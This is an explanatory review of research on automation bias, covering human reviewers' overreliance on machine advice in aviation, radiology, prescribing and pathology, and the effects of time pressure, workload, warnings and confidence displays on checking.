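# Reducing automation bias: what works in the laboratory and what works on the job

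## Automation bias and how it is scored

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert from it, instead of checking for oneself. It can affect anyone who makes decisions based on software recommendations, such as a pilot reading an automated checklist, a radiologist whose software marks suspicious areas on a scan, or a programmer approving changes written by an AI system. Organisations often put a person in that position to catch the machine's mistakes, so the bias affects whether human oversight is worth having. Researchers have looked for ways to reduce it since the 1990s, but much of their testing took place in experiments, and it is unclear how well remedies that work there would work under a full caseload and a deadline.

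Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give a cockpit example of an omission error: an aircraft on autopilot drifts off its altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not correct the drift although the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan. This counts as automation bias because verification, which means checking the advice against other evidence, was possible and the pilot skipped it. Somebody who follows a faulty instruction with nothing to check it against has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

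Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. A design that puts the evidence in front of people might cure the weak form but do very little for the strong one. The researchers' proposal to leave out errors that people make because an employer has given them an unreasonable workload is more debatable. This makes sense for assigning blame but less sense for counting errors, since a tumour that an overloaded radiologist misses has still been missed. Mental workload (the demand that all current tasks together place on attention and memory, also called cognitive load) is also part of the ordinary conditions in which any countermeasure has to work.

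Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which is too little monitoring of a system that usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and concluded that it overlaps with automation bias, with attention central to both. The two are hardest to tell apart in omission errors, because the data look the same whether an operator had stopped watching or had taken the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. Some later reviewers use the two terms interchangeably.

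### From cockpits to AI

The first experiments were in aviation. In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist instructed them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of these pilots shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as omission and commission errors caused by using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and much of the later literature starts from this definition.

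An experiment from the same research programme shows how the two errors are counted. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes 80 undergraduates who each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

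On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average. Students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six, so the misses can't be explained by the events being hard to spot. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student resisted all of them. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped so much on the 88 events where it worked. Scoring only the 12 events where it failed would have made students seem better off without it.

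In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, from healthcare and several other fields. They pooled results and estimated that wrong advice from clinical decision support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The bias varied with the user's experience, trust and confidence, and with workload, task complexity and time limits. As Skitka had found with students, most studies reported that the software improved overall performance but also introduced new errors.

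The fullest review for AI systems is Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), which covers 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Their main conclusion is that an AI system's explanations often made it more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Some explanations strengthened misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Effort spent on verification did reduce complacency. Romeo and Conti included only quantitative, experimental studies, so their review provides little evidence about everyday work.

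The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy and notes that evidence of it in work with generative AI has grown since the previous edition in January 2025. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The review says the usefulness of remedies depends heavily on context.

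*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The article requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. This is a modest requirement, since most of Skitka's students made errors by following their aid even though they knew it could be wrong.

### The mammography experiment

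The most often cited figures on the size of the effect among professionals come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard code for breast findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. They were wrong for 12 of the remaining 40, an advice error rate (the share of cases in which the system's advice is wrong) of 30%.

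| Experience of the radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were right, but differed more when they were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, correctly read fewer than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

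The radiologists never read the images without suggestions, a limitation noted in the study, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, some of the fall would have occurred anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce. Sánchez accepts that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible, but seems right not to use it to estimate the size of the effect in routine screening.

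The protective effect of experience is less settled than the table suggests. A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it, while the rate for very experienced readers did not change. This fits the mammography result, but there were only 30 readings for each level of experience. However, Jovchevski and colleagues report that a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found experienced pilots *more* prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Perhaps experience helps people judge a suggestion on the screen more than it helps them notice that one is missing.

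Omission errors in radiology can also be large. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined a set of 60 cases that the researchers had deliberately stocked with AI errors. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. This study included the unaided comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked, but it had only ten readers.

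### Counting both kinds of mistake

All of these figures cover cases where the machine is wrong, but a fair score also has to cover cases where it is right. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and underreliance is the share of correct advice that they reject.

Suppose a system advises on 100 cases and is right in 90. A reviewer follows 6 of the 10 wrong suggestions, so overreliance is 60%, and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones, so underreliance is 10%. Suppose also that each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting right advice always gives a wrong answer and rejecting wrong advice always gives a right one. The reviewer then gets 85 cases right, 81 by accepting right advice and 4 by rejecting wrong advice.

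Now the employer introduces a countermeasure that makes the reviewer more sceptical. The reviewer follows only 4 of the wrong suggestions, so overreliance drops from 60% to 40%. This would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. But the added scepticism also leads the reviewer to reject 12 correct suggestions, up from 9. The reviewer now accepts 78 correct suggestions and rejects 6 wrong ones, for a total of 84 correct decisions, one fewer than before.

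The general formula makes the reason plain. Write *e* for the advice error rate, *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance, all as fractions:

share of correct decisions = (1 − *e*)(1 − *u*) + *e*(1 − *o*)

Overreliance reduces accuracy only in the fraction *e* of cases where the aid is wrong, and underreliance only in the others. At an error rate of 10%, each percentage point of added underreliance cancels nine points of reduced overreliance. The countermeasure in the example cut overreliance by 20 points but added 3.3 points of underreliance, more than the 2.2 that would have cancelled the benefit. At the 30% error rate of the mammography experiment, the same two changes would have added between three and four correct decisions per hundred. An experimenter who plants many errors can therefore find a benefit that disappears when errors are rare, even if people behave the same way in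 both settings.

In this example the reviewer would also have done better by accepting everything, which gives 90 correct decisions. But this count treats all mistakes as equal, which they seldom are, so it does not justify removing reviewers. If the two extra errors that the countermeasure catches are missed cancers, and the three extra rejections lead only to a second look, 84 correct decisions may well be preferable to 85. Somebody has to make that judgement openly, using both rates, and cannot do so if a study reports only overreliance.

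The two-answer assumption is also a restriction because BI-RADS has more than two categories. A radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The inexperienced group answered wrongly 80.2% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, so that figure is an upper limit on their overreliance.

A stricter measure of the bias counts only the cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to a wrong suggestion. Goddard and colleagues proposed this measure, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, adopts it. It isolates the machine's influence better than plain overreliance does, because a person who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. If the reviewer in the example would have got 2 of the 6 cases wrong without help, this measure counts 4. However, researchers must collect a first answer before they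 show the advice, and asking for that answer may change how people treat the advice.

### Countermeasures and kinds of evidence

There are five types of countermeasure. Uncertainty displays show how likely each piece of advice is to be wrong, so that people can focus their checking where it is most needed. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice, most simply by having them make their own decision first. Compulsory checks are steps in live work, such as alerts or approval prompts, that a person must complete before the work can continue. Their known weakness is approval fatigue, in which people examine requests less closely as the requests repeat. Training teaches people how a system fails, sometimes by letting them practise on its failures. Incentives, accountability and workload rules change what people stand to gain from checking, or how much time they have for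 it.

Experts have recommended several of these measures for years. In the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggested showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The reviews disagree about training. Goddard and colleagues list it among the measures that reduce automation bias, while Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded shortly before that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

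The evidence comes from two very different settings, which is part of the difficulty. Laboratory evidence here means studies in which researchers choose the cases, know the right answers and control when the advice is wrong, and the decisions affect nobody outside the study. It includes flight simulator studies and experiments with professionals, such as the mammography experiment with practising radiologists. Workplace evidence comes from people doing their jobs with a live system. It includes trials inside a running service, records of which advice staff accepted, and seeded errors, which an organisation deliberately adds to the work to see whether reviewers catch them.

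Breast screening has both kinds of evidence. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women in the national screening programme had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by the standard two readers. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. This is consistent with the mammography experiment, because a reader who is badly misled by wrong suggestions can still find more cancers over a year if most suggestions are good. The trial measured cancers found and workload, so its results do not show how often radiologists accepted a wrong suggestion.

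## What time pressure and mental workload do to checking

Checking a machine's advice takes time and attention, and when the machine is usually right, most checks find nothing. Skipping a single check can be sensible, even though the skipped checks add up to many missed errors. A simple decision rule helps explain why people stop checking and which parts of the choice a deadline or a heavy workload would change.

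### When a check is worth making

Suppose that a reviewer checks a piece of advice only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the advice is wrong, and *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error. *L* is the reviewer's loss if the error gets through, and *c* is what the reviewer gives up to make the check. The left side is the loss the reviewer can expect to avoid by checking.

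Suppose a missed error gives the reviewer 60 minutes of rework, a check takes 2 minutes, and a check catches 70% of errors. A reviewer who expects 2% of the advice to be wrong can expect a check to save 0.02 × 0.7 × 60 = 0.84 minutes of rework. That is less time than the check takes, so the reviewer skips it. A reviewer who expects 20% of the advice to be wrong can expect to save 8.4 minutes, and so makes the check. The reviewer starts checking at an expected error rate of just under 5%.

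These numbers are only an illustration, but the rule implies that people will check a system less as it becomes more accurate. Over 100 cases at a 2% error rate, checking everything would take this reviewer 200 minutes and save 84. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) similarly warn in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that more accurate software may not solve the problem, because highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. The rule also counts only the reviewer's own loss. If an error would do ten times as much harm to a patient or customer, and the reviewer felt all of that harm, a check would be justified even at the 2% error rate. Employers influence both *L* and *c* through incentives and workload.

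Time pressure should raise *c*, because a minute spent checking now delays everything else in the queue, and lower *d*, because a hurried check finds less. Suppose it doubles *c* to the equivalent of 4 minutes and halves *d*, the chance of finding an error, to 35%. For the reviewer who expects 20% errors, a check then saves an average of 4.2 minutes and uses the equivalent of 4, so it is barely worth making even though the advice hasn't changed.

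*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) provides some support for the effect on *d*. In its experiment, 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, answered 16 clinical questions from memory and then again with a literature search limited to three, six or nine minutes. No machine gave advice, so the results show the effect of searching alone. On questions where participants felt little time pressure, searching raised the share of correct answers from 36.1% to 64.7%. Where they felt a lot of pressure, the share rose only from 30.7% to 41.0%, and they more often gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The grouping relies on how rushed participants said they felt, and hard questions probably make people feel rushed, so question difficulty may explain some of the gap. Still, the rule leaves out the possibility that checking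 can lead people to abandon a right answer.

The rule also assumes that people deliberate more than they do. Skitka's students guessed that their aid had an error rate of about 18%, and they could check it just by looking at the gauges, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. They may have had little to lose in a simulated flight, but it seems unlikely that they weighed up each instruction. A habit of accepting advice would produce the same errors.

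### Competing tasks and difficult checks

Older research attributed much of automation bias to competing tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people became complacent about automation when they handled several tasks at once. Lyell and colleagues cite that paper as one source of what they call the prevailing view in human factors research, that automation bias occurs only when people multitask. The finding fits that view reasonably well, since looking at one task takes attention from the others.

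In their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found automation bias when people had only one task, typically diagnosis, where it was complicated to check whether the machine was right. They concluded that the bias is associated with the mental workload of the decision, whether that comes from several tasks or from one difficult one. An earlier experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Lyell and colleagues describe, suggests what makes checking difficult. People monitored some displays that were gauges with the danger zones marked, and others that showed raw numbers, which required them to remember the critical values for four types of reading. They did worse with the raw numbers.

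Lyell and colleagues tested workload directly with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system, and each patient's list included one medicine dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the dangerous medicine for another three, and for the remaining three missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. It was therefore wrong for half of the patients for whom it gave alerts. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them in a drug reference built into the system.

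Students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with the faulty software. They wrongly left out a safe medicine in 7.4% of cases without alerts and 64.3% with a false alarm. This is a large effect for people who had an authoritative reference within easy reach and had been told to use it.

Extra workload, however, made no detectable difference. Short cases had three medicines and three relevant facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result, while long cases had eight medicines and nine facts. With the faulty software, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79.2% of the short cases and 75.0% of the long ones. Interrupting students mid-check with a dose calculation also had no clear effect.

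Workload may still be harmful despite this result. Even without alerts, students missed about as many errors in the short cases (45.8%) as in the long ones (48.3%), so the long cases may not have been hard enough to show a difference. After an interruption, students could see where they had been from the half-finished order still on the screen. They also had no time limit, so they could take longer over a long list.

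In 2018, the researchers analysed how much cognitive load the students in the same experiment had experienced, and found that those who made omission errors had experienced *less* load than those who did not. Somebody who skips a check has less to think about, so the measurement may show how much effort students put in rather than how much the task demanded of them. A study that only compares the reported load of people who err with that of people who don't could therefore miss a real effect of workload, or even find it reversed.

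A third analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), measured checking from the system's log of when students opened the drug reference and for how long. In cases where students opened it, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 26.6% with the faulty software and 18.2% with the correct software. They spent 19.5% of their time on it in the long cases and 33.6% in the short ones. The extra workload therefore reduced checking relative to the size of the task, but it did not increase errors. Students who failed to open the relevant page made more errors, and the researchers think it very likely that less checking caused them. However, the researchers did not assign students to check or not to check, so more careful students may have both checked more and made fewer errors.

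Students often opened the right page and still made the wrong decision, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". With the faulty software, 46% of students missed the dangerous medicine despite having opened the page that showed the problem, and 35% did so even without alerts. With false alarms, 45.9% left out the safe medicine after opening the page that contradicted the alert. For these students, *d* was therefore lower than the 0.7 in the illustration, although the reference was easy to reach and a pharmacist had helped confirm that it contained the answer.

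One proposed explanation is that trusting the machine makes people pay less attention to the evidence in front of them. If so, the advice lowers *d*, and the four terms of the rule are not independent. Clicking on a reference page would also be a poor measure of whether someone has checked the advice. Students who avoided omission errors spent 28.4% of their time on the reference, against 24.7% for those who made them, a small difference given the number of errors involved.

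### Logic puzzles with and without a timer

The prescribing experiments had no deadlines. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) added a deadline in two online experiments with members of the public. Participants acted as doctors treating a series of sick aliens. For each alien, they read a list of symptoms and a set of rules, then chose one of several medicines. The best medicine earned a full point, an acceptable but inferior one half a point, and a wrong one nothing.

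An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. It also named an intermediate symptom that supported its choice, and participants could check this symptom against the rules. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. A mixed group got one of these two arrangements or no help, chosen at random for each puzzle. A comparison group never had help. Overreliance here is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants followed.

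Participants under time pressure saw one clock counting down the session and another counting down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The second clock turned orange, then red, then went negative, but participants could take longer. Those who had answered first got a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider.

In the second and larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timers throughout or without them.

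| Help from the AI | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

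Without a timer, the three groups with help did not differ reliably in score, speed or overreliance. With the timer, people who saw the advice straight away became much faster than the other two groups and followed more of the bad recommendations. Their overreliance rose by a statistically significant 18 percentage points. For people who answered before seeing the advice, it rose by 8 points, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal.

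The extra overreliance lowered scores surprisingly little. Two-fifths of the recommendations were bad, so an 18-point rise in overreliance affects only about 7 puzzles in 100, and some of those still earned half a point. People also worked faster. At 41 seconds per puzzle, someone can finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with about 22 at 55 seconds. The timer hurt people without AI the most. Accepting advice quickly was a good strategy for treating as many aliens as possible, but whether it would be a good one in an emergency department depends on how much the wrong medicine harms the patient.

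The main comparison in the first experiment, with 159 people, found no clear difference. Each participant did four five-minute sessions, alternating between having the timers and not having them. Among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without the timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed group followed the most bad advice, 59% without the timers and 65% with them. Under time pressure, it also scored lower (0.65) than the groups that always saw the advice the same way (0.72 and 0.75).

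Swaroop and colleagues found a likely reason for the timers' small effect in the order of the sessions. People who began without a timer and then did a timed session kept working quickly in a later untimed session, unlike in their first. The researchers suggest that people learn a fast way to do the task and keep using it, even if it makes them less accurate. They therefore gave each person only one condition in the second experiment.

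If the habit is real, it matters a good deal outside the laboratory, because nearly everyone in a busy job has worked against the clock before they use a new system. A quiet afternoon may not be enough to restore careful checking. But the evidence is thin. The sessions lasted five minutes each, so the experiment can't show whether the habit lasts for days or weeks. Practice alone would also make people faster in later sessions, and separating its effect from the habit would require a group that did all four sessions without the timer.

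In both experiments, people who followed more bad advice in the first half also tended to follow more in the second. The researchers then split participants in the second experiment into two halves by how much bad advice they followed. With or without the timer, the more sceptical half scored better than both the AI alone and people without help. The more reliant half did not do so consistently. An average can hide this difference between a group that uses the advice well and one that mostly copies it. Short personality questionnaires did little to predict which group a person would be in.

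Unlike in most real work, everything needed to solve the puzzles was on the screen, and the AI's explanation was easy to verify. Participants also couldn't draw on experience. A pathologist who has seen thousands of slides might need less time to spot bad advice, or might trust a quick glance too much.

### Pathologists against a countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the 2026 pathology study, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a real AI system. In each round they judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because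 25% is the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test.

In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert whose first estimate was right followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In another 29, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong estimate. The 38 cases were split evenly between images with and without the countdown, so time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make it more severe. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it.

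The difference in severity comes from two groups of 19 cases, and the size of the error varied widely within each, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points. A gap of about eight points could easily arise by chance, and the researchers describe it without testing it statistically. The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right, so it is not an overreliance rate and can't be compared with the 59% in the puzzle experiment. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since experts don't always give the same estimate when they see an image again two weeks later, and nobody made a second estimate without the AI.

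The evidence is firmer for how far the experts moved towards the AI's prediction. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant difference. The AI still helped overall. With the countdown running, the average error was 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 without it. But the experts' slightly greater reliance on the AI under time pressure increased their errors on the images where it was wrong.

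A face-matching experiment also gave mixed results. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 members of the public viewed pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They decided whether both photographs showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their decision on 17.7% of pairs after two seconds of viewing and on 14.8% after ten. But they did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when they had less time, perhaps partly because there were only two errors at each viewing time. On those errors, seeing the system's answer reduced accuracy relative to participants' first answers by 44.4% after two seconds and by 31.1% after ten. The researchers had predicted a larger reduction under time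 pressure, but there were far too few errors to settle whether they were right.

### Why the experiments disagree

The pathology study cites *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) as evidence that people rely less, rather than more, on a machine under time pressure. The paper reports two experiments in which participants searched X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the advice came before the search, the shorter time made results worse with or without the aid, but when it came after people had inspected the image, the shorter time hurt only those working alone.

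These results measure performance, which makes it hard to infer how much people relied on the aid. The aid alone mostly did better than the people using it, so hurried participants should have improved if they had simply copied the more reliable aid. Time pressure improved overall performance in neither experiment. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that an earlier study, Rice and Keller (2009), did find such an improvement. In that study, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it, while people under time pressure complied with the aid and matched or beat it. Differences in tasks and time limits may explain some of the conflict between the two findings.

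The effect of time pressure seems to depend on when it applies. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) tested people on spatial reasoning and on estimating quantities. It separately varied how long they could study the problem before giving a first answer and how long they could consider the AI's suggestion before giving a final one. The effect of limiting study time depended on the task. People followed the AI more when they had more time to consider its suggestion, and otherwise tended to keep their first answer.

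A plausible explanation is that time pressure pushes people towards whichever answer takes the least further effort. They would then accept advice they see before forming a view, but keep an answer they have already committed to. This would explain why the timer raised overreliance so much more among Swaroop's participants who saw the advice straight away, and why Cao and colleagues saw less reliance when people had to reconsider quickly. The face-matching result fits too, because participants had only a short look at the faces but unlimited time to respond to the system's answer. Rieger and Manzey's first experiment is harder to explain this way, because the advice came first and participants still got no benefit from the more reliable aid when they had less time.

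The experiments also measure reliance differently. Hua and colleagues point out that hurried people had more reason to change their answers, because more of their first answers were wrong and so conflicted with an accurate system. This kind of reliance is mostly useful, and would have shown up as lower underreliance if they had reported it that way. The pathology study measures movement towards the AI's prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. Neither study measures overreliance, which is the hardest to measure with a realistic system because such a system makes few errors.

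Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured checking more directly than studies of reliance do. In their experiment, 45 novices glimpsed each X-ray image before it was hidden, then had either five or ten seconds to uncover it piece by piece with a mouse. For half of the images, an aid that was right 85% of the time told them whether the bag contained a gun or a knife. When there was no weapon, participants uncovered less of the image with five seconds than with ten. This makes sense, because people who find a weapon stop early anyway, so a deadline cuts short the searches of those who have found nothing. But a screener who has found nothing yet can't know whether the bag is safe. If the aid marked it as safe and there was a weapon in the part they never uncovered, they would make an omission error.

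All of these experiments create time pressure with a countdown of seconds or minutes, and none followed people doing their actual jobs. The pathology researchers note that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a countdown on each one. People working through a queue can save time on one image and spend it on another, which a countdown on each image prevents. They might look quickly at the easy cases so they can check the doubtful ones properly, or they might skip checks all day to get home on time. Experiments with a ten-second timer can't show which they would do.

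## Uncertainty displays, explanations and warnings

Reviewers can save their time for doubtful cases only if they can tell which cases are doubtful, so designers try to help by adding a signal to the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, separates designs that push people to consider the evidence for themselves from designs that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Four kinds of signal are meant to give people that understanding, and each requires the reviewer to do something different.

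| Signal | Example | What the reviewer has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy figure | "This system is right in 90% of cases" | Remember it, and decide how much to check without knowing where the errors are | Seconds, once |
| Confidence signal for the case | A red, orange or green light beside the advice | Glance at it, then check the doubtful cases properly | A second or two per case |
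| Explanation | Highlighted areas on a scan, or written reasoning | Read it and compare it with the evidence | Up to about a minute per case |
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes" | Remember it and stay alert on every case | Seconds, once |

These times are rough estimates, and they leave out the check itself, which may take much longer.

Under the checking rule, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, a general figure or warning can change *p*, the expected chance of an error, only by the same amount for every case. A confidence signal changes *p* for one case at a time, so it is the only one of the four signals that is strictly an uncertainty display. An explanation can lower *c*, the effort of checking, or raise *d*, the chance of finding an error, but only if comparing the explanation with the evidence is easier than doing the task again.

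### Warnings and accuracy figures

General warnings are easy to add, and most people who use AI have seen one. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, notes that the same standard text often appears with many types of response, and says it is uncertain how effective such disclaimers are.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings and accuracy figures. Participants classified 60 tissue samples as positive or negative for a made-up disease, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system put its answer above each image. It was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples (16.7%), always on samples with the same 60–40 split of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

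In the first experiment, some students read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. In the other two, only some of the online participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of errors on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
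|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people online) | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

When the AI was on and gave a wrong answer, any participant who erred had given the same answer as the AI, because there were only two options. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message did best, but it was reliably better than no message only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The two wordings did not differ reliably. Neither message made people do worse when the AI was right, so the added caution did not noticeably raise underreliance.

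The same general warning seemed to work in the second experiment but made almost no difference to AI-assisted decisions in the third. When the two experiments are pooled, overreliance was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. The warning probably has some effect, but people who had no AI made errors on only 4% of the same samples, so most of the harm remained. The warning may help more after the AI is turned off. At that stage of the third experiment, of the people who had used the AI, only those who had not read the warning still made reliably more errors than people who had never had AI help.

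Participants followed the AI even though they did not think it was nearly perfect. In the first experiment, those who saw no message guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than the guesses of either group that had read a figure. Participants lacked information about where the errors were. All the errors fell on one type of sample, and a warning that named it would have shown people where to look. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats descriptions of an AI system's failure patterns as a separate category from general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

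### Confidence in the individual case

A confidence signal is useful only if its numbers reflect how likely the advice is to be right. It is well calibrated if advice marked as 80% likely to be right is right about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level. The raw output of an AI model often looks like a probability but is poorly calibrated, so developers have to compare it with known outcomes.

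A good uncertainty display has to separate right advice from wrong advice as well as be calibrated. Suppose two systems each give 10 wrong answers in 100 cases. One displays 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a reviewer choose what to check. The other, also calibrated, displays 99% on 80 cases and 54% on the remaining 20. About nine of its ten errors are among those 20 cases, so a reviewer could concentrate on them.

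Researchers built a calibrated display for a 2023 experiment on knee scans. Their AI system gave each scan a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a ruptured ligament. They divided this range into nine bands and used 2,273 earlier scans to measure how often the system was right in each band. Clinicians saw the percentage for the scan's band next to the diagnosis, with a coloured bar. Before the clinicians started, the researchers showed them examples of right and wrong diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system when its confidence was low.

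Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed 200 ligaments twice, once with and once without the AI, at least two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and cut the average reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. In 833 of the 8,000 AI-assisted diagnoses, clinicians received correct advice and were right after being wrong alone. They went from right to wrong in 132 diagnoses where the advice was wrong, and these made up 45.5% of all their mistakes with the AI.

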